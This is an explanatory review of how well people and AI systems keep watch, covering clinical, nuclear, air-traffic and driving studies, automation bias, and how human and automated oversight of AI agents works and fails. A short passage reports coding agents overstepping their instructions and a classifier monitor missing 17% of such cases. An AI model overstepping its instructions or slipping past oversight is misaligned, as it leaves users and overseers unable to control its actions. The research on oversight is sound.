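Fewer errors in the notes did not lead to a clear improvement in patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial, run from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

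The two results are compatible. The raters in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of the errors therefore probably did no visible harm within two weeks. If the tool cut failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors, it would prevent two or three failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need more than 80,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

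Experts again rated the notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, more highly when clinicians had the tool. But the trial found no improvement in several specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians had no extra incentives to act on the alerts. The review covered only alerts that the model raised, so it can't provide a hit rate for the model, but it shows that clinicians left much of the good advice at least partly unused.

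## What has been tested in control rooms, air traffic control and driving?

Direct comparisons of people and AI are rarer outside medicine. Researchers have tested language models in reactor simulators, on test rigs, and on radio exchanges between pilots and air traffic controllers. No published test appears to have had a language model and a plant operator or controller keep the same watch for a full shift. Driving offers far more evidence from live operation, but that evidence concerns systems built only to drive.

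### Nuclear control rooms

Nuclear plant operators watch temperatures, pressures, flows and alarms, and may see nothing abnormal for an entire shift. When a reading changes, they have to work out whether something in the plant has failed or whether only the sensor has.

Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a system built by Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that divides this job among three programs. The first, PRO-AID, compares live readings with those that a physics-based simulation predicts for a healthy plant. Mismatches indicate a fault, and PRO-AID gives a probability for each fault that could explain them.

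A simplified example shows how physics can expose a bad sensor. When a heater warms a flowing liquid,

heater power = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Suppose 2 kg of liquid sodium flows past a heater every second and warms by 100°C. It takes about 1.3 kilojoules to warm one kilogram of sodium by 1°C, so the heater must be supplying about 260 kilowatts. If the outlet thermometer starts to read 20°C too high, the same calculation gives 312 kilowatts, while the heater's own meter still shows 260. A faulty flow meter could cause the same mismatch. But if a second thermometer further along the pipe still shows the expected temperature, the outlet thermometer is probably wrong.

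The second program, a symbolic engine, turns PRO-AID's reasoning into a structured record and restricts the language model's output to what that record supports. The language model then explains the fault in plain language and answers operators' questions about it. Argonne's engineers tried the system at a facility that tests components for sodium-cooled reactors, where it diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the problem. A single fault is weak evidence of reliability. PRO-AID also detected the fault, so the trial did not test whether the language model would have noticed it.

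The engineers restricted the model because language models sometimes make false statements. There are other good reasons to keep them out of the detection step. A physics check can run on every reading with little computation, and engineers can work out in advance which faults it will reveal. A language model runs only when software calls it, and many models make mistakes when keeping running totals. But PRO-AID will miss any fault that doesn't disturb anything in the simulation, and the language model will then have nothing to explain.

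Other researchers have given language models the plant readings directly. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), software turns sensor values into sentences and passes them to GPT-4o, which advises the operator. The model quoted the values correctly to two decimal places and asked for more information when a situation was ambiguous. This is useful in an assistant, but quoting a temperature correctly is much easier than noticing that it is wrong. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) went further in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance*, building an agent to help operators with various tasks in a reactor simulator. Both systems were designed to assist the people on watch, not replace them.

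In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory discuss adding a chat window to VIPER, a program that helps staff judge equipment condition and plan maintenance. They warn that an invented answer could lead operators to the wrong conclusion. Their experiments on how people use such answers were still under way.

Most uses of language software in the nuclear industry are outside the control room. In *Natural Language Processing in the Nuclear Industry*, Fayyaz, Elouataoui and colleagues (2026) review studies in which the software recommended maintenance, extracted information from work orders and helped check compliance with rules. They call for more testing in real conditions.

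American regulations help explain this. For safety-critical software, 10 CFR 50 Appendix B requires a documented design basis, comprehensive testing and full traceability of the system's logic. According to Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, AI has largely stayed in non-safety roles because it is hard to trace how a language model reaches a recommendation. A plant can therefore use a model to summarise work orders much more easily than to protect the reactor.

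To make a model more traceable, Lee trained a small one on reactor documents and identified the six units in its final layer that changed most. When all six were switched off, a score for how closely the model's answers matched reference answers fell from 0.150 to 0.139. The units evidently affect the answers a little, but this result is far from explaining why a model recommended closing a particular valve.

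### Read-back errors in air traffic control

Pilots must repeat safety-related instructions over the radio, and the controller has to check each repetition, called a read-back. If a controller clears an aircraft to descend to flight level 100 (about 10,000 feet) and the pilot reads back "one one zero", the aircraft may level off 1,000 feet too high. The controller hears the mistake only once, often while planning an instruction for another aircraft.

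Pilots rarely read instructions back wrongly. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City*, listened to ten hours of ordinary radio traffic. Controllers gave 1,169 instructions, and pilots read nine of them back wrongly (0.77%). Eight of the nine errors were wrong radio frequencies. Controllers left two of the nine uncorrected (22%), compared with 11% in a similar study from 1993, but nine errors are too few for the difference to mean much.

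Controllers seem to miss more read-back errors when the radio is busier. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021), in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, cite studies from the 1990s in which controllers caught 90% of these errors from aircraft cruising between airports, 63% in airport towers and 50% from aircraft approaching to land. Most missed errors do no harm. The paper also cites an estimate of one runway incursion for every 163,000 uncorrected errors.

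Helmke and colleagues think a useful automatic detector should catch at least half of the errors, with no more than about one false alert in ten. Otherwise controllers would probably start to ignore it. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues later tested a detector for Icelandic airspace, described in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*. The detector turns speech into text, extracts the instructions and compares them using hand-written rules. A small language model then confirms or rejects some of the alerts.

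In one test, six controllers acted out 76 exchanges, most of which contained deliberate errors. The other test used recordings of about 2,200 real exchanges, 87 of which contained an error.

| | Exchanges with an error | Errors caught | Correct exchanges flagged | Alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted exchanges | 67% | 82% | 24% | 13% |
| Real recordings | 4% | 82% | 7% | 67% |

Helmke and colleagues call the last column the "false alarm rate", although that term usually refers to the column before it. The detector flagged a smaller share of correct exchanges in the real recordings, but two-thirds of its alerts there were false because errors were rare. It caught 71 errors and raised 145 false alerts, about 19 per hour of speech. To meet the target of one false alert in ten while catching the same 71 errors, it could have raised only eight false alerts.

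Most of the false alerts came from misunderstanding words rather than mishearing them. The rules alone produced 163 false alerts. Perfect transcripts reduced the number to 113, and having people interpret those transcripts as well reduced it to 19. Better language models could therefore help considerably, since they are good at interpreting varied wording.

The real recordings also allow a rough comparison with people. Controllers left 22% of the 87 errors uncorrected, and the software missed 18%. But controllers may have noticed some harmless errors and let them pass. The researchers also found the errors by checking candidates from an automatic search, so the 87 may exclude errors that software tends to overlook. They do not report how many of the uncorrected errors the software caught, and how much it would add to safety depends on that number.

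More recent studies use larger language models. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one, Qwen3-14B, on 1,140 transcribed exchanges from Chinese air traffic, with artificial errors in many of the read-backs. A small classifier first suggests a label, such as "correct", "incorrect" or "incomplete". The language model then receives that label and some similar examples, and compares the details before choosing a label. This combination labelled 91% of the incorrect read-backs correctly, compared with 72% for the classifier alone.

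With only written instructions, the same language model labelled 43% of all exchanges correctly, so it needed the classifier and examples. A smaller version was 88% accurate overall and took 3.2 seconds per exchange. Deng and colleagues compare that time with the average of 4.7 seconds pilots take to respond to an instruction. The difference would leave a controller little time to react to an alert. They do not give a separate false-alarm rate.

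In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 constructed read-backs, 700 of which were wrong. Six models without special preparation scored only 71% to 79%, while always answering "wrong" would have scored 70%. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of the six but underestimated the danger in 46% of all cases. Training on similar examples raised the scores of three small open models to between 93% and 95%.

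Models had particular trouble noticing when a pilot left out a condition. If a controller says "climb to FL350 after RIVER" and the pilot reads back "climb to FL350", most of the words match, but a pilot who forgets the condition may climb too early. GPT-5.4, the strongest general model in the study, did only a related task. It extracted the details of 500 real instructions and got everything right in 44% of them. Chang and colleagues asked 40 controllers to rate how serious different errors were, but not to judge the read-backs that the models judged.

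Success with artificial errors may not carry over to real ones. The small language model in the Icelandic detector caught 98% of artificially generated errors in text and 82% of those that controllers acted out, but only 43% of the real ones. Part of the drop occurred because the model had learned to recognise only wrong details, while in about half of the real errors the pilot gave no read-back in time or repeated only part of the instruction. Artificial tests can miss such errors because their designers have to guess which ones will occur. None of these read-back detectors was advising controllers during live work, and the studies do not show how detection by people or software changes over a shift.

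A pilot can also repeat an instruction perfectly and then do something else. In *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) compare radio messages with surveillance data to check whether each aircraft does what it must within a set time. The checking logic gave the expected answer in all 1,495 artificial situations. On real traffic, the whole system had an F1 score of 85 out of 100 against violations that people had marked independently, though that score alone does not show how often the system missed a violation.

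### Driverless cars

Drivers have to watch continuously because a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo reports that these taxis had driven about 271 million miles by the end of June 2026.

The main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers the first 56.7 million of those miles. Its human benchmarks come from police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven. Human Progress lists these reductions in crash rates:

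| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 93% |
| Involving pedestrians | 92% |
| Involving cyclists | 82% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 82% |
| Side impact | 74% |

TechSpot notes that such studies came from Waymo itself. That makes a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, important. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, who would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance.

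Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher. The San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable (Streetsblog USA, 2026).

### The dispute over the human benchmark

Streetsblog USA also objects that the human safety bar is "way too low". The average crash rate includes crashes by drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and crashes in old cars without automatic braking. A driverless car could have a lower rate without being safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

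Insurance data address part of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Old cars therefore explain very little of Waymo's advantage. But some drivers of new cars are also tired or distracted, so these data don't show how Waymo compares with attentive drivers.

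Crash rates are also hard to calculate because American companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes but not how far the cars travel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can include every company that reports. Its results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes in Waymo's study, although the mix of crash types doesn't show how often crashes happen.

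### What crash rates show about machine attention

Attention matters more in some kinds of crash than in others. A driver who runs into the car ahead has often failed to notice it slowing down, while even an alert driver can be hit from behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Both reductions are larger than the overall reduction of 68%, as we would expect if constant attention were part of the advantage.

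However, crash rates don't measure how often a human or automated driver misses a hazard. A car that keeps its distance and obeys speed limits can overlook something and still have time to stop, so the comparisons can't separate caution from better detection. They also don't show whether human drivers' crash rates rise over a shift while Waymo's stay constant. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an automated system can keep watch and act on what it detects for millions of miles with fewer crashes than average human drivers.

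Even other driverless cars do not necessarily share this record. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared companies in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers, who are a closer match for a taxi service than the general public. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human benchmark, while Cruise's was significantly higher. Cruise had driven less than a million miles without a driver, but the contrast is a reason to judge each system on its own record. The results also do not apply to cars that rely on a human safety driver to step in, since safety drivers can stop paying attention.

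Waymo's results are even weaker evidence about language models. Waymo built its system for driving, with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) that scan in every direction many times a second. The cars also work only in areas the company has mapped and tested. A language model that receives a plant's readings every five minutes has no such constant view, and nobody has tested one on a single task at a scale comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles.

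## How well can people supervise an AI that is usually right?

When an organisation does not fully trust an AI system, it usually asks a person to check the system's work. This is a vigilance task in which the targets are the AI's mistakes. As the AI improves, the targets become rarer, and the task becomes more like Mackworth's clock test.

### The job that automation leaves behind

Psychologists objected early on to having people monitor automatic systems. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered how far to automate air traffic control, with options ranging from a fully automatic system to one in which controllers made the decisions with better displays. They were especially wary of automatic control with a human monitor. Citing Mackworth, they warned that people with little to do become bored and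 inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. To take over in an emergency, a monitor also needs to know what the traffic was doing just beforehand, and an inattentive monitor will not know this.

Fitts and colleagues recommended that machines monitor people, rather than the reverse. Equipment could, for example, stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. On railways, staff already kept the trains moving while automatic devices guarded against collisions. The foreword to their report says that some readers will disagree with this view, and the report acknowledges that people did monitor electrical substations. A later text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society calls the once radical idea a cornerstone of modern system design.

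Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why engineers keep creating the monitoring job. Engineers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, which in practice are watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator has had less practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. The automatic controls may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until they no longer could.

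An alarm can monitor the system in place of a person, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not force them to pay attention, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot tell in real time whether each decision is right, only whether it looks acceptable. This objection is weaker when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a pharmacist can look up a dose that a language model extracted from a 300-page file much faster than they could read the file. But looking up the dose would not reveal a second drug that the model missed.

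### How complacency develops

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Complacency is a closely related problem: people check an automated system too rarely because it seems to be working.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

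After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. Busy people turn to the tasks that visibly need attention, which is sensible as long as the automation works. This is a concern for clinicians and controllers, who rarely have only one task.

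The automation in this experiment failed far more often than a good AI system would. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) expect people to disengage further as AI becomes more reliable, which would leave them least prepared when it makes a mistake. They also warn that each member of a team may assume a colleague or the AI will catch a failure, though they know of very little research on this.

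The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, adds to the problem. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 reports and a reviewer misses 20% of the errors, so 20 get through. A better AI makes only ten errors, but the reviewer now misses half of them, so five get through. Patients are safer with the better AI, but a hospital that tested its reviewers on the old one would underestimate the risk, because it would expect only two errors to get through.

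### Wrong advice on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

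| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The middle column includes any benefit from correct advice, so the drop compared with working alone may be smaller than the one shown in the table.

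*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, compared radiologists' performance with and without AI. Ten mammogram readers from the National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read cases without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product, while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 cases. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

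Following the AI's mistakes may not be the whole explanation. In the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% on their own to 39% with the AI, meaning they raised fewer false alarms with it. Perhaps they had become more cautious about reporting anything. The AI's scores may also have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the AI marked three areas but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that mammogram on their own, and two did with the AI.

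The eye-tracking results suggest that readers still looked at the cancers that the AI missed, but may often have dismissed them. They made 0.44 fixations a second on these cancers instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the drop of 32 percentage points in the hit rate. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test, so the result does not show how often such harm occurs in ordinary screening. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it.

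Experienced readers may resist an AI's false alarms better than its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked one, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as normal with or without the false mark. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern is plausible because a reader can examine and reject a spot the AI has marked, but has no mark to examine when the AI misses one.

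People do not always follow bad advice. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

### Checking what a language model writes

A language model's mistakes can change what doctors do even when the doctors have interpreted an image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees had put in the right diagnostic category, they still changed the patient's care to follow the wrong estimate, which would not have shown up if the test had recorded only the category.

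Doctors also let errors through when they check a model's writing. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 doctors did not deal adequately with the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

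More than a fifth of these drafts were faulty, so errors were too common for the prevalence effect to be a likely explanation. Doctors also make mistakes in replies they write without AI, and the experiment does not show whether replies written with AI contain more errors overall.

Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a paper reviewing software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in computer-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in raw transcripts are common and often produce obvious nonsense, but a language model's errors may read as smoothly as the rest of the text. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot. Checking also takes time, averaging 4.5 minutes per draft note in one simulation.

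### Approving an agent's requests

Programming agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of these requests. Careful users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users approve carelessly. Judging how well they supervise the agent would require knowing the share of harmful requests they refuse, which can't be calculated from the approval rate.

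As users gain experience with an AI agent, they more often let it work without approving each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, rather than supervising less. These figures don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

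Constant requests for confirmation can train people to ignore them. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It often stopped with an unclear error message, and operators got used to pressing P to proceed, in some cases hundreds of times a day. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. One operator restarted the machine several times without knowing it was delivering an overdose each time.

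### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been distracted by a phone throughout the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact.

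The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent, but then waited a second before responding. Uber had added this delay to stop the car braking violently for false alarms, and was relying on the operator to handle real emergencies.

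The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

The Uber crash shows how engineers can make an automated system less cautious because they assume that a person is paying attention. Uber chose slower braking in exchange for fewer false alarms, which was acceptable only if the operator was alert. A single crash cannot show how often human monitors stop watching.

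### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they do not use, and that the first operators of an automated plant rely on what they learned from running it by hand, which their successors will never have done. If this applies to AI, supervisors will get worse at recognising its mistakes the longer they use it.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after, when doctors used it for some patients but not others. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to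 10.5).

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres also became busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Rushed or tired doctors might find fewer adenomas.

Another reason for doubt is that the doctors' detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than their rate without AI a few months earlier, although AI usually raises detection in trials. Perhaps their skill declined by more than the AI could make up for, but a change in patients or workload would also explain why both later rates were low. Three months is a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen. The study is a good reason to monitor doctors'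 unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose by using AI.

### Which remedies have evidence?

One remedy is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which online volunteers chose healthier ingredients for meals. The volunteers relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first than when it showed the advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. In breast screening, ScreenTrustCAD successfully applied the same principle by hiding the AI's result from the two radiologists until they had finished their own assessments.

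The drawback is that the person saves no time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made every decision and also had to check the computer.

Another option is to plant known errors, as airports do with simulated threats in baggage images. The field experiment on blood cells suggests that this may make reviewers less reluctant to flag errors without making them better at recognising them. Planted errors also let a hospital measure how many errors its reviewers catch, which would otherwise require a second check. Bainbridge objects that operators will stop trusting a computer if engineers artificially make it fail more often. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one straight after the decision, might reduce this loss of trust.

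There is less support for showing users how confident the AI is. Dratsch suggested it in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, along with making users feel accountable for their decisions. But a confidence score on each mark cannot warn a reader about a cancer that the AI has not marked. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, 72 physicians assessed six written cases with a language model. According to the trial's entry on DecenTrialz, a clinical trial listing site, the method combines information about the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Six cases are too few to show whether people would still heed the colours after months of use.

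*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations of AI advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. An explanation that takes longer to check than the original task is therefore unlikely to help.

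There is good evidence for rotating staff in laboratory vigilance tasks, where breaks usually reduce the decline in performance, but much less evidence that rotation reduces complacency about AI. Sharpe and colleagues list rotation among the methods that researchers still need to compare in realistic simulations. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, complacency appeared within 20 minutes, so changing staff every few hours would probably be too infrequent. Giving the supervisor fewer other tasks might help more, since people in that experiment were good at noticing failures when monitoring was their only task.

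Organisations can also send people only selected cases, which makes targets more common among the cases they see. In breast screening the effect is limited. Jeremy Wolfe, who demonstrated the prevalence effect in baggage searches, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if 0.4% of women have cancer, clearing half of the women raises the rate among the rest only to 0.8%. To reach 10%, software would have to clear 96% of the women without missing any cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that radiologists may also unknowingly shift their criterion when their list contains more cancers than usual.

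The Swedish trial is the strongest evidence that selection can work, although radiologists there still read every mammogram. In a fully selective system, nobody would review the cases the software had cleared. Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way, with an AI classifier approving most actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's own tests on a small set of real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. A user who approves almost everything may miss more, but the approval figures can't be compared directly with this miss rate.

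Bainbridge recommends that operators preserve their skill by running the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or else by practising on a simulator. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that health workers regularly do important tasks without AI. This proposal is sensible given the Polish result, but it includes no test of how much practice is enough.

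### Legal duties and the dispute over them

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They should also remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

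These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Critics doubt that rules like these protect anyone. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) discusses similar requirements for human review in American states and warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". In Spatola's own research, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Time pressure and productivity targets make this more likely, because it takes officials longer to question the system than to agree with it.

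Dickerson goes further and says it is a design failure to have a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions. Dickerson argues that false confidence in that person is worse than having no oversight, because it leads organisations to use systems they would otherwise consider unsafe. The Tempe crash supports this argument. It also shows that the person may take the blame, since the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

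There is also good evidence that people can be an effective safeguard. Reviewers removed most of the serious errors from computer-transcribed notes, and the radiologists in Milan rejected wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. People can also notice problems that the designers did not foresee, which Fitts and colleagues considered one of the main advantages of including people in a system. Bainbridge adds that the public will not accept some high-risk systems without a human role. Article 14 requires more than a signature, because someone without the time or information to disagree with a system cannot oversee it effectively.

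The two sides disagree more about what counts as human involvement than about whether to keep people involved. Spatola wants agencies to test whether users can still detect an AI's failures after using it for a long time, and whether they can override it in practice. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch. A company could therefore provide the training, the warnings about automation bias and a stop button without finding out whether its supervisors notice the system's mistakes.

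## What would show that an AI monitor is reliable enough?

When faults are rare, even a monitor that never reports one can have an excellent average score. Before relying on a monitor, the people running a plant need to know how often it misses faults, whether it gives the same answer for the same readings, and whether it reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it defines what counts as a failure and the conditions in which the system will run. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks the information to decide and refers the case to a person. They count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, because the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time.

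### Reliability apart from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents 12 measures for AI agents, based on four properties taken from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. The properties are consistency (getting the same result on every attempt), robustness (coping with changed conditions), predictability (having confidence that matches results) and safety (limiting the harm that failures do).

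They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research questions and 26 customer service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made software tools fail at random, and asked agents afterwards how confident they were.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

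An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The most accurate agent averaged 0.85. It would get this average if its five attempts all had the same result on 77% of tasks and one attempt differed on each of the rest.

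A monitor that misses the same leak every time is also perfectly consistent, so consistency is useful only alongside the miss rate. Together, the two measures show whether running the monitor several times would help, because repeated runs can catch a leak that it misses occasionally but not one that it always misses.

The most accurate agent completed 80.0% of its tasks, but its confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. In random pairs of one success and one failure, it was more confident about the success only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The best agent on this measure reached 75%. Confidence can match accuracy on average without helping people find errors. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence for its right and wrong answers.

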